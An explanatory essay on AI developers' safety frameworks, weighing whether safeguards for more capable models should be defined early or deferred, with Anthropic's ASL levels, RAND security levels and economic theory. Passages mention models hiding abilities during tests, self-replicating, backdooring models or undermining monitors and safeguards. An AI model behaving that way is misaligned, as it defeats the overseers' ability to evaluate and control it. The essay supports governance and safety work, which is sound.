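# Deferring the definition of safeguards for more capable AI models

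## What companies leave undefined, and the reasons they gave

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company states which model abilities would be dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but governments have since started to ask for them, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one.

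Safeguards are easiest to define for models that exist or will exist soon. For more capable models, several companies have committed to define the safeguards later, by a stated point. These safeguards are for the most dangerous models, so it matters exactly what the companies postpone and what must happen if the safeguards are defined late.

### How thresholds, tests and safeguards fit together

The core of a framework is an if-then commitment. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive described the company's version. If an AI system shows certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic will not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards are in place. The "if" half is a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability. The "then" half is a safeguard level, the set of protections the company must have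 at that threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) pointed out that parties don't have to agree that the danger is near, only that certain situations would call for certain measures if they arose.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses biological weapons as an example. If a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail, its developer would need two protections. It must prevent users, including its own staff, from getting that help from the model, through usage restrictions, monitoring or training the model to refuse. It must also have good enough security that nobody can steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run the model without those restrictions. The developer must not deploy the model, even internally, if it can't prevent misuse. If it can't prevent theft,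 it must secure the weights as well as it can and not develop any more models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

A company has to test a model to learn whether it has crossed the threshold that requires safeguards, because it cannot infer the model's abilities from its design. It has to test early, since training may carry the model past the threshold before anyone notices. Anthropic (2023), in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, therefore used warning-sign evaluations, which are tests that trigger somewhat below the level of real concern. The gap between the trigger and the threshold is the safety buffer. Anthropic measured it in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without improvements in technique. It promised to test after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer. A model just below the trigger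 at one test could then reach at most four times the trigger point by the next, which is still short of the threshold at six times. This works only if dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with compute and the testers have put the trigger in the right place. Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet establish a true upper bound on what a model can do.

### Postponing a threshold, a test or a safeguard

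A company can defer any combination of these parts, and Anthropic's 2023 policy contained several such combinations. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) began with ASL-1, for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at ASL-2, and no model had reached the higher levels. The table shows the state of those higher levels in September 2023.

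| Level | Capability threshold | Test | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 | Written: substantially greater risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | Partly written: five placeholder tasks for autonomy; misuse tests still in development | Written, and in preparation |
| ASL-4 | An early guess | Promised | A sketch of possible measures |
| ASL-5 and above | A remark on what might belong there | Promised | Nothing |

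Even the level that Anthropic had "defined" lacked some of its tests. Anthropic was still working out with outside experts what to measure for misuse. For autonomy, the policy had a concrete procedure. Its five sample tasks included building a simple computer worm and planting a backdoor in an open-source language model, and each was meant to take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks would trigger the evaluation. Magic, a company that builds coding models, postponed its tests more openly. Its framework describes "illustrative" capability levels and, as METR records, commits the company to developing detailed evaluations before it deploys frontier coding models.

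A company can write down a threshold without settling what counts as evidence of having reached it. Anthropic (2026), looking back on its policy in February of that year, reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. A company can also decide that it has met a threshold without waiting for a test result. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In November 2026, the company announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met this threshold, basing the judgement on the models it expected to build. *Derived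 from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this announcement with Anthropic's assessment, dated a day earlier, that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

A company can define a capability threshold without fully defining the safeguards that go with it, as Anthropic did with CBRN-4, a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It appears in the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared in December 2025. A model reaches it when it can substantially help a moderately resourced state programme with expert teams to develop such weapons, for instance by designing new ones. Two months after that comparison, Anthropic still described the safeguards for ASL-4 and above as largely undefined.

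If a model with this ability arrives, employees, regulators and critics can all cite the written threshold to argue that the promised safeguards are now due. They may disagree about the test results, but they know what the disagreement is about. If the company instead had a complete plan for guarding the weights against foreign intelligence services but had not said which ability calls for it, the company would never be obliged to carry out the plan, however capable its models became, and nobody outside could show that it was late.

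Postponing the safeguards is the better choice only if the framework also has a default rule for what must happen if a model reaches the threshold while the safeguards are still missing. Anthropic's first policy had one. If a model came close to the next level's risks, the company was not to resume training until it had defined that level and put in place the measures against theft and escape. METR found rules of this general kind in most of the twelve frameworks, with nine setting conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

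Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI can no longer leave every future threshold undefined. For each serious risk they identify, they must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

### Defining a safeguard and putting it in place

Deferral here means putting off defining a safeguard. Building it is a separate task, which a company may also reasonably put off as long as no model needs the safeguard yet.

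Anthropic defined its ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023, about twenty months before it activated them in May 2025. Security had to make it unlikely that criminal or terrorist groups could steal the model's weights, and expensive for states to do so. World-class experts had to attack the deployed system and fail to extract help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. Automated systems had to look for attempts at misuse, and the company had to log its own staff's use of the model. The policy listed these measures as in preparation, and almost none were due immediately. Anthropic had to have the protections against theft in place before training an ASL-3 model and the protections against misuse in place before deploying one.

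During those months, people could work towards the written definition. Amodei told the summit that Anthropic's teams for security, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) had greatly increased their hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. A level without a definition gives people only a vague target, or none. Anthropic guessed in 2023 that adequate security for ASL-4 would probably take new research and several years of planning. Postponing such a definition also leaves a company less time to build and test the safeguard after specifying it.

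### Anthropic's iterative commitments

Deferral began with the first framework, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. Anthropic credited the general idea of such a policy to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. It coined the term "iterative commitments" for its approach to the upper levels. The company would define ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately, ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and so on. This way, there would always be rules for the next model without anyone having to write the rules for all future models.

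It is unclear whether Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 covered its safeguards. A reader would take the general statement to include them, but the numbered commitment and the summary table mention only ASL-4's capabilities and warning-sign evaluations. On the narrower reading, Anthropic had set a date for defining the threshold and the test, but could leave the safeguards unwritten until the default rule required them.

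Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the United States government's biosafety levels, which specify safety measures for laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials. In both schemes, the precautions become stricter as the danger grows. Like a biosafety level, "ASL-3" refers primarily to a set of safety measures, and an "ASL-3 model" is shorthand for a model whose abilities call for those measures.

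Anthropic admitted in the same document that the comparison with biosafety does not hold at the highest levels. The highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that people writing the rules can study, while the higher AI levels cover systems that nobody has built. Anthropic compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it", since it would have to act on parts of the policy before it could reasonably specify others. It also expected levels beyond ASL-4, whereas the biosafety scale stops at four.

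A laboratory normally knows which organism it is about to handle, whereas an AI developer learns what a model can do during training or afterwards. Amodei argued that progress in general is predictable, but that the moment when a model acquires a specific skill, including a dangerous one, is not. He asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of spontaneously acquiring a dangerous power, such as firing a rocket boost. An engineer in that industry could promise to inspect every new car, but would find it much harder to design the right brakes for a power that no car had yet shown.

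Anthropic said it deferred this work because an attempt in 2023 to define all future levels and their safety measures would "almost certainly not stand the test of time", since practical experience with ASL-2 and ASL-3 models was likely to change the definitions. Its undated summary, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, says that ASL-4 and the levels above it were "too far from present systems".

Distance from present systems will eventually stop being a reason to wait, because each new generation of models shortens it. Companies could cite doubt about whether a text will last indefinitely, since they can always say that another year of experience would improve the draft. An iterative commitment therefore needs a deadline to be a commitment at all. Both reasons also seem to apply more to safeguards than to thresholds. A company can say that helping a state design new weapons would be dangerous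 without knowing what kind of system will be able to do it, but the right protections depend much more on how the system works and how people use it.

In 2023, the claim that early definitions would not last was a forecast. Anthropic offered some support for it in 2026, when it recalled that language models had essentially been chat interfaces at the time of its first policy and had since begun to browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions. Safeguards designed only for chat would have become outdated. However, this is the company's account of its own decision, and its 2023 sketch of ASL-4 already covered more than chat. The sketch included automated monitoring of all use, inside and outside the company, for attempts to copy the weights or interfere with training runs. It also called for an affirmative case, a documented argument that the model would not undermine its safeguards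 or cause a catastrophe. Anthropic presented all this as speculation that was likely to change a great deal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still listed "iterative" as one of three principles for managing the risks.

Defenders of deferral argue that safeguards written for systems nobody has built would probably be wrong, and that a company should write them once it has evidence from the capability level below. Critics argue that a company free to write or change its own terms later is asking to be trusted. The blogger thezvi made this point about Anthropic's 2026 revision in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

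## Deciding whether to specify safeguards now or wait

Once a company has set a capability threshold, it has to decide when to specify the safeguards that go with it. If it does so immediately, it has little evidence about the models that will need them, but if it waits, it may finish too late or have to work under pressure. The best time may differ from one safeguard to another. In 2023 a company could already describe protection against spies in some detail, but nobody knew how to show that a very capable model would not try to undermine its developer.

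### What a company gains by waiting

A company that waits learns more about the threat. In its first policy, Anthropic expected ASL-4 models to be hard to test, because a model might notice the test and hide its abilities, and because it is hard to predict what many models could do together. The first problem calls for ways to inspect the inside of a model, and the second calls for limits on how models communicate. A company that ranks these safeguards before seeing either problem is mostly guessing.

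Safeguards specified years ahead might also prove unnecessary. Anthropic defined its levels by how much risk a model adds to what would exist without it, so a model could move down from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from that baseline so that one developer's recklessness would not excuse another's.

A company that waits can also learn from the level below. Anthropic expected the expert attacks it required at ASL-3 to take at least many dozens of hours per topic, and it planned to refine the method over time. After such an exercise, a company knows which of its defences failed and how much staff time they took, and it can use that knowledge to specify safeguards for the next level.

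Early promises can also lock a company in. It hires people and signs contracts for the promised measure, and if it later switches to a better one, outsiders may see a retreat. Some promises may also prove impossible to keep. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's complaint that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that nobody will follow in practice. They also report that Anthropic now considers it "overly rigid" to specify safeguards for more distant levels.

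A company that promises expensive safeguards has a reason to find that its model falls just short of the threshold that would require them. This perverse incentive is a real problem, but it comes from the expense, so it is the same if the company writes an equally expensive requirement at the last moment. Waiting helps only if the company uses the time to find cheaper protections that work, or to learn that it needs fewer of them.

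### What the delay costs

Waiting leaves the people who build the safeguards without a clear target. METR considered such targets one of the main benefits of these policies, because a developer can use them to decide which protections to improve first. A head of security can't easily ask for money to meet a standard that the company won't announce for two years.

A missing definition also weakens the threshold, because crossing it has no stated consequence unless the framework has a default rule. Under a strict rule, such as Anthropic's original ban on further training, the undefined level is on paper the strictest of all, because no set of measures satisfies it. But the halt has no stated end, and a company that wants to resume training then has a strong incentive to write the least demanding definition it can defend.

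Waiting also leaves outsiders less to check. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, recommended that companies define verifiable risk thresholds, and the same reasoning applies to safeguards. A year before the deadline, an auditor can ask whether a company is on schedule to meet a written standard, but if the company hasn't written one, the auditor can only ask whether it still intends to.

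The most serious drawback of waiting is that the people defining the safeguards may by then know which requirements would be inconvenient. Nobody knows this while models are still far from the capability threshold. Near the threshold, they may have a finished model, its test results, a list of the protections already in place and a forecast of the revenue from releasing it. They can then choose a requirement that the model already meets. They may do so in good faith, since evidence about what is feasible arrives at the same time as evidence about what is profitable.

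### When better information justifies the wait

Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide how precise to make a law. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist, analysed it in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, is defined before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much of its meaning for a court to decide afterwards. Rules take more work to write because somebody has to investigate the question in advance, while standards take more work to use because every driver has to guess what a court would decide and every court has to work it out. Kaplow concluded that frequency matters most. If the same situation comes up thousands of times, one careful investigation at the start takes less work than thousands of guesses. If it comes up rarely, or differently each time, it is wasteful to work out answers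 in advance for cases that may never occur.

A promise to have "adequate" safeguards at the next level works like a standard. For a single company, Kaplow's analysis seems to favour waiting, since the company will cross a given threshold for the first time only once, and perhaps never. But according to Williams and Freund, many other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and lawmakers later built on these frameworks. A good definition that others can copy gets used far more often, which makes the early investigation more worthwhile.

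Kaplow also assumes that guessing the content of a standard takes time and legal fees, whereas an AI company's security team may have to build for years based on its guess. In his examples, a judge decides what the standard requires of a driver. With deferred safeguards, the company decides what to require of itself, after seeing which safeguards it already has. Kaplow's comparison of costs therefore supports deferring the content only where somebody else, such as a regulator, will decide or at least review it.

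The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a different reason to wait in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a planner who can develop a natural area now or later. Development is irreversible, and the planner will learn more about the benefits over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that developing a valley yields 10 and preserving it yields either 0 or 16, with equal odds. Preservation is worth 8 on average, so a planner who must decide now will develop. A planner who can wait to learn the value of preservation will preserve the valley half of the time, for 16, and develop it otherwise, for 10. The average is 13, which is 3 more than developing now yields. Arrow and Fisher called this gain from keeping the choice open quasi-option value. It exists even for a planner who doesn't mind risk, and it justifies waiting as long as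 the delay loses less than 3.

A company that writes down its safeguards now can still amend them next year, though doing so would somewhat damage its reputation. The steps it can't reverse mostly come from developing the dangerous model. Nobody can recover stolen model weights once they have spread, and METR warned that systems able to copy themselves might be impractical to shut down. Arrow and Fisher's argument for keeping options open is therefore strongest as a reason to delay the model. It supports waiting to define a safeguard only where the definition would commit the company to something expensive to undo, such as a specially built data centre.

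Their model also assumes that the planner learns by waiting. But a company can learn much of what it needs to know about safeguards only by building them and letting people attack them. Karnofsky (2024) takes a similar view in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, which argues that early release followed by iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk at a satisfactory pace. When Anthropic announced its first policy, it likewise expected to need rapid course correction. But a company must have a definition before it can correct it, so iteration is a good reason to publish an imperfect definition and revise it, and a weaker reason to publish none.

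### Keeping the promise when the model exists

A company that waits to define safeguards may have different incentives by then, as well as more knowledge. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, which economists call time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper on economic policy. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect them. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build. At each moment the government does what is best from then on, and the outcome is worse than if it had been unable to change its mind.

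A default rule that promises a halt has the same weakness. The rule is meant to make the company prepare. If product teams and investors believe the company won't release a model without safeguards, they have a strong interest in getting the safeguards built. Once the model exists, the halt can no longer improve those preparations and will only cost money. If staff expect the company to relax the rule at that point, they have less reason to prepare, and the company becomes more likely to need an exception.

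Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everybody can see when a policymaker departs from them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For instance, they suggested that new rules take effect only after a two-year delay. Specifying safeguards early serves the same purpose only to the extent that the company finds the text hard to amend. Anthropic's first policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on the board, and required the company to publish changes before acting on them. Those requirements made changes visible and somewhat slower, but they were much less of an obstacle than a law.

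The theory fits less well where the company still has a lot to learn. In Kydland and Prescott's basic argument, the government already understands the effects of its choices, so it gains little from discretion. An AI company may change a rule because it has become inconvenient or because the company has found that it was wrong. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, shows how hard it can be to tell these reasons apart. It imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if models appeared deceptive or pretended to share their developers' aims. The post claims that models have since done or nearly done these things, so companies should now act as if they had made that commitment. People may have grown used to behaviour they would once have found alarming. But they may also have learned that its early forms are less dangerous than they would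 have guessed in 2020. Because nobody wrote the commitment at the time, any reconstruction of it relies on hindsight.

Even a company with steady intentions could not write a complete definition. Oliver Hart and John Moore studied this difficulty in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), where a buyer and a seller agree on a future trade. They can't describe every future situation precisely enough for a court to verify which one has occurred, even if both of them will recognise it. They therefore leave gaps and agree on a procedure for revising the terms. But they can also discard the contract and negotiate a new one, which limits what the original can achieve. A party that has to invest beforehand may invest too little, for fear that the other will take part of the return when they renegotiate.

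A safety framework has similar gaps. A company and its testers may agree that a model is dangerous without being able to prove it to an outsider, and nobody can list all the forms that the danger might take. If gaps are unavoidable, the procedure for filling them deserves as much care as the safeguards themselves. It should state who writes the missing part, by when, and what the company may not do until then. Teams may also fear renegotiation, since one that spends two years on a demanding security system may discover that management has settled for something simpler.

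Hart and Moore's contracts, however, have two parties, either of whom can refuse a revision, while a voluntary framework has only the company. The people who would suffer from a catastrophe haven't signed anything, and they have no say when the company decides what the framework left unspecified. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and Moore emphasised that the owner of an asset can exclude others from using it, which gives the owner power over whatever the contract doesn't cover. The company owns the model, so it makes any decision the framework leaves open. A default rule changes this only if somebody can enforce it, such as a regulator or a board willing to accept the loss.

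### The debate over the unwritten levels in 2023 and 2024

Much of the public argument took place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic published its policy. Several of the main participants had helped develop such policies or had ties to the companies.

METR noted that a developer might need major advances in basic science before it could contain an AI system capable of causing human extinction, or of automating AI research and so bringing that danger closer. Nobody could predict how long those advances would take. METR suggested that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause in such cases. The policy might still let the developer continue if it considered its competitors' progress unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted other means of preventing it, and told its employees, its board and state authorities that its own work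 was no longer safe.

Hubinger (2023), an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, gave a more direct defense of leaving safeguards undefined in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He thought that developers could, with careful engineering, reliably test whether a model could do something harmful if it tried, but did not yet know how to test whether it would try. He therefore wanted every policy to contain "an explicitly empty hole" where the safety tests would go for models that might be able to seize control from humans. Progress in understanding how models work internally would fill the hole. Until then, companies would be unable to scale past that point and would have to move resources into the missing research.

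Hubinger's plan depends on companies being unable to proceed to more capable models until the safeguards for those models are defined. He also gave a political reason for adopting policies immediately, with their strictest conditions reserved for later models: companies and governments are much more willing to give up potential future value than value they already have. The same reasoning supports writing those conditions now, because a company will accept a demanding definition most easily while the model it restricts is still hypothetical.

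Readers who discussed *RSPs are pauses done right* disagreed about how much a company could responsibly specify in advance. One wanted each policy to name its tests, the safeguards that would follow and the reasons to expect them to work. Another replied that Anthropic and METR had left this out because writing such a policy was a hard open problem, not because they were reckless. A third accepted Anthropic's policy as an outline with a promise to finish the key parts later, but would have preferred tentative ASL-4 tests and the company's best current safety argument, with an admission that the argument was not good enough. But one commenter warned that demanding concrete measures could push researchers towards whatever was easy to measure, and another contributor feared that a test of understanding written too soon would evaluate the wrong thing.

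The strongest argument for leaving safeguards undefined is that a bad test can do more harm than no test, because a company that passes it may believe, and tell others, that its model is safe. This danger is much smaller with a draft test that doesn't give companies permission to proceed if they pass. *Responsible scaling policy TLDR*, a short summary of the idea on LessWrong, took this middle position. It said that it was too early to know which measures would work, but that it was still better to make a tentative plan.

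Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, supported responsible scaling policies as a compromise, though he would have favoured a global pause if everyone had shared his views. He put the chance of transformative AI (AI that would radically change the world) within a few years at more than 10%, and thought that sufficient protections could not realistically be ready in that case. He thought the best rules would be very hard to design, and his instinct with such problems was to let somebody make a first attempt, learn from its shortcomings and iterate. He argued that the most valuable step was to agree that a pause might become necessary, and that people could revise the conditions for it afterwards. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company.

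Some readers objected that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or which safeguards would allow it to continue. A defender pointed to the detailed ASL-3 conditions. These largely answered the objection for ASL-3, but not for ASL-4, for which Anthropic had published only a sketch. Karnofsky's own forecast also makes iteration less reassuring, because if security takes years to build and dangerous models might be only a few years away, there may be time for just one or two attempts at the upper levels.

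Campos (2023), who had worked on AI standards and studied safety rules in dangerous industries, challenged this optimism in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He asked for evidence that any industry had substantially raised its ambitions within five years of a weak first version. He could think of aviation, but its improvement had taken decades and a series of crashes. He also objected to vague language, such as Anthropic's statement that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. "Unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, so if it happened, nobody could say whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky.

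Campos wanted companies to start by setting the amount of risk they would accept, expressed as a likelihood and a severity. He pointed to nuclear power, where the American regulator requires designs to keep the theoretical frequency of core damage to one in 10,000 years. Companies could then choose safeguards to meet their target. This would answer part of the objection to early specification, because a limit on risk doesn't become outdated when the technology changes. But the limit would be difficult to apply to AI models. Engineers can calculate the frequency of core damage because they understand reactors, and Campos himself stressed how little anyone understood about AI models.

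A reader replied to Campos that adopting imperfect policies would make better regulation easier to enact later. The reader expected AI's growing economic importance to keep creating opportunities to revise the rules, so Campos's argument seemed to depend on AI advancing too quickly for anyone to use those opportunities. How many chances there will be to revise the rules is probably the central disagreement in the debate. Someone can tolerate leaving a level's safeguards unwritten only if they expect many chances rather than one.

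Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, expected even preliminary policies to reduce risk by creating urgency around key protective measures and making a pause more likely if those measures aren't ready. He did not consider such policies a substitute for regulation. His argument is persuasive for ASL-3, where Anthropic had named the measures, but less so for a level where nobody knows which measures are needed.

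Leaving safeguards undefined also risked letting supporters judge a policy by what they hoped it would later include. Oliver Habryka, quoted in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, complained that people conflated the one real policy, Anthropic's, with an ideal version that METR's staff had in mind. By November 2024, *The current state of RSPs* could present it as common ground that it is good to plan responses to warning signs in advance. A few months later, a reader rereading Hubinger's post thought his plan looked worse than before, partly because Anthropic had still not added requirements for ASL-4.

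### A comparison with invented numbers

People in this debate disagreed mainly about how likely different outcomes were and how bad they would be, but they rarely wrote down their estimates. A simple calculation shows which estimates matter. All figures below are invented unless the text names a source.

Suppose a company can specify its next safeguard level now or wait two years. If it specifies now, there is a 60% chance that the specification will be wrong, which would cost $50 million in wasted work and replacements. If it waits, there is a 10% chance that a model will reach the threshold before the safeguards are ready. Being unprepared would cost $500 million, through a long halt, harm from the model, or both. The expected costs are:

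- Specify now: 60% × $50 million = $30 million
- Wait: 10% × $500 million = $50 million

On these figures the company should specify now. The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Specify now | Wait | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $50 million | Specify now |
| Chance of being unprepared falls to 5% | $30 million | $25 million | Wait |
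| Cost of a wrong specification rises to $100 million | $60 million | $50 million | Wait |
| Cost of being unprepared falls to $250 million | $30 million | $25 million | Wait |
| Early specification is certain to be wrong | $50 million | $50 million | Equal |

Waiting becomes the better choice when the chance of being unprepared falls below 6%, when a wrong specification costs more than about $83 million, or when being unprepared costs less than $300 million. The last row is relevant to Anthropic's original reason for waiting, which was that early definitions would almost certainly not last. Here, even complete certainty that the definition will be wrong only makes the two choices equal. The cost of the mistake also matters, and a company can reduce it by publishing a draft that it expects to revise.

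However, the calculation overstates the case for specifying now, because it assumes that a company that specifies early will always be ready in time. Suppose the company still has a 2% chance of being unprepared if its specification is right and a 7% chance if it is wrong. Its overall chance of being unprepared is then 40% × 2% + 60% × 7% = 5%. This adds 5% of $500 million, or $25 million, to the cost of specifying now, bringing it to $55 million, slightly more than the cost of waiting.

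Early specification is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of being unprepared by enough:

(chance of being unprepared if it waits − chance if it specifies now) × cost of being unprepared > chance of a wrong specification × cost of a wrong specification

In the corrected example, the left side is $25 million and the right side is $30 million. Faster AI progress can reverse which side is larger. If the chance of being unprepared were 30% with waiting and 15% with early specification, the left side would rise to $75 million. A draft that is cheaper to correct can also reverse the result. If a mistake cost $20 million instead of $50 million, the right side would fall to $12 million.

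The cost of being unprepared is the hardest figure to estimate, and a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh everything else in the comparison. Anthropic's first policy covered catastrophes causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If being unprepared brought even a 1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, that alone would add $1 billion to the $500 million. The left side of the corrected example would become $75 million, and specifying safeguards now would be clearly better.

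Most of that loss would fall on people outside the company, so a company and a regulator could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to wait. A company that counted only its own lost sales might put the cost of being unprepared at $250 million and decide to wait. A regulator who counted everyone's losses would want the safeguards defined immediately.

The chance of being caught unprepared rises as models approach the threshold, so waiting may no longer be the right choice, even if it was a year ago. A company has to repeat the calculation with each new generation of models, early enough to leave time to build the safeguards it specifies.

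## What to write now about a level no model has reached

A company can write something useful about a safeguard level without specifying all of it. It can name the attackers its security must stop without choosing the security measures, or promise to prove that a model is safe without saying what the proof will contain. It can also publish a guess at what the safeguards will be. Even if it writes nothing about the safeguards, it can say what it will stop doing until they exist. Writing less leaves the company less to correct later, but it also gives outsiders less to check.

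### From a full list to an empty cell

A list of measures is the most detailed option. Anthropic wrote one for ASL-3 in 2023, before it had a model that needed it, and many of the measures were specific. Anthropic had to keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days, maintain an inventory of all software used in development and deployment, and use cryptographic signatures so that nobody could slip in altered code. If somebody found a way around the safeguards and it could lead to a catastrophe, the company had to fix it promptly, for instance within half the time the harm would realistically take to occur.

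An auditor can check most such items, such as whether the logs go back 30 days, without judging how dangerous the model is. But a company can meet every item and still be unsafe, because the list contains only what its writers thought of. Anthropic partly covered this gap by also requiring a result, which was that the expert attacks fail against every form in which the company offered the model, including any service that let customers retrain it. Anthropic conceded that a model might never pass if the company released its weights.

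#### Naming the attacker

A company can also specify only the result. For protecting weights, the usual way is to name the attacker who should fail. RAND, an American research institute, set out the best-known scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which has five security levels:

| Level | Attackers that the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
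| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

RAND found that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic noted this in 2026 when it explained why a single company might be unable to meet its highest levels.

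Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies this scale to abilities that its models may not have yet. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. For weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The framework adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of concrete measures, which RAND did not consider a complete standard. Google DeepMind expects the measures needed for each level to change substantially.

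This largely answers the objection that early definitions won't last. A list written in 2026 may be useless against the hacking tools of 2029, but a requirement to stop crime syndicates automatically becomes stricter as the syndicates improve. Outsiders can also dispute the choice of attacker. Google DeepMind concedes that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but argues that higher security isn't justified, given automated defence and social adaptation. Somebody who expects defenders to adapt slowly can reject that argument years before such a model exists.

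Outsiders have a harder time checking that a company has reached the level. An auditor can hire professionals to imitate a criminal gang but not an intelligence agency's top-priority operation, so such tests are weakest at the levels meant for the most dangerous models.

A company can also set an objective that nobody knows how to meet. If it promises to halt until it reaches SL5, nobody knows how long the halt will last. That may be the right promise for a sufficiently dangerous model, but the company should say that the halt has no known end. Google DeepMind's security levels are less strict than they look. The company can accept a lower level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because other developers apply similar security to similar models. If every developer had poor security, each could use the others' poor security to justify its own.

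#### Promising an argument

There is no comparable scale for misuse or for harmful acts by the model itself, so a company may promise an affirmative case instead. Google DeepMind calls this a safety case and requires one once a model reaches one of its main capability thresholds, or "critical capability levels". Staff develop safeguards and test them, for instance by trying to get past the model's refusals. They then assess the remaining risk, and an internal governance body decides whether that risk is acceptable before the model's external release. Staff may revise the case if incidents after release undermine it.

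This duty matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's biology tests, for example, couldn't show whether the risk was low or high. With such results, a company that must prove its model is safe has failed to do so, while one that must act only when somebody proves the model is dangerous doesn't have to do anything. A company can therefore decide in advance who bears the burden of proof, even if it can't yet say what a good proof would look like.

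Outsiders can examine the evidence in a safety case and challenge its weakest premise only if the company publishes it. Google DeepMind has not promised to publish its safety cases, and its own governance body decides whether the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind can also argue that releasing a model adds little risk if another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, an argument Anthropic ruled out in 2023.

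#### Publishing a guess

Anthropic's 2023 policy ended with "Early Thoughts on ASL-4", a non-binding sketch. Anthropic guessed that the level might apply once AI had become the main source of national security risk in a major area, such as cyberattacks, or once an unprotected model could cause millions of deaths. It might also apply to a model that could survive and gather resources in the real world indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it, or to one whose weights would massively help a malicious AI programme.

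The sketch of the safeguards was fairly concrete:

- Theft should be prohibitively costly even for a state that had help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself. Anthropic mentioned the physical standards of intelligence agencies, software protection fit for top-secret material, and test break-ins by people who already had privileged accounts.
- Alarms from the automated monitoring of all use should trigger a shutdown procedure, and red teams should confirm that a model can't do harm too quickly for the monitors to catch it.
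- External audits should help to verify these measures, because an accident could do great harm to people outside the company.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a shorter sketch for its Critical level, the highest of four. Microsoft writes that security for such models needs further work and investment, and that the requirements "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging and physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights. Because weights are very large files, a slow connection gives defenders time. A thief would need about three months to copy one terabyte of weights if the only link out carried one megabit per second.

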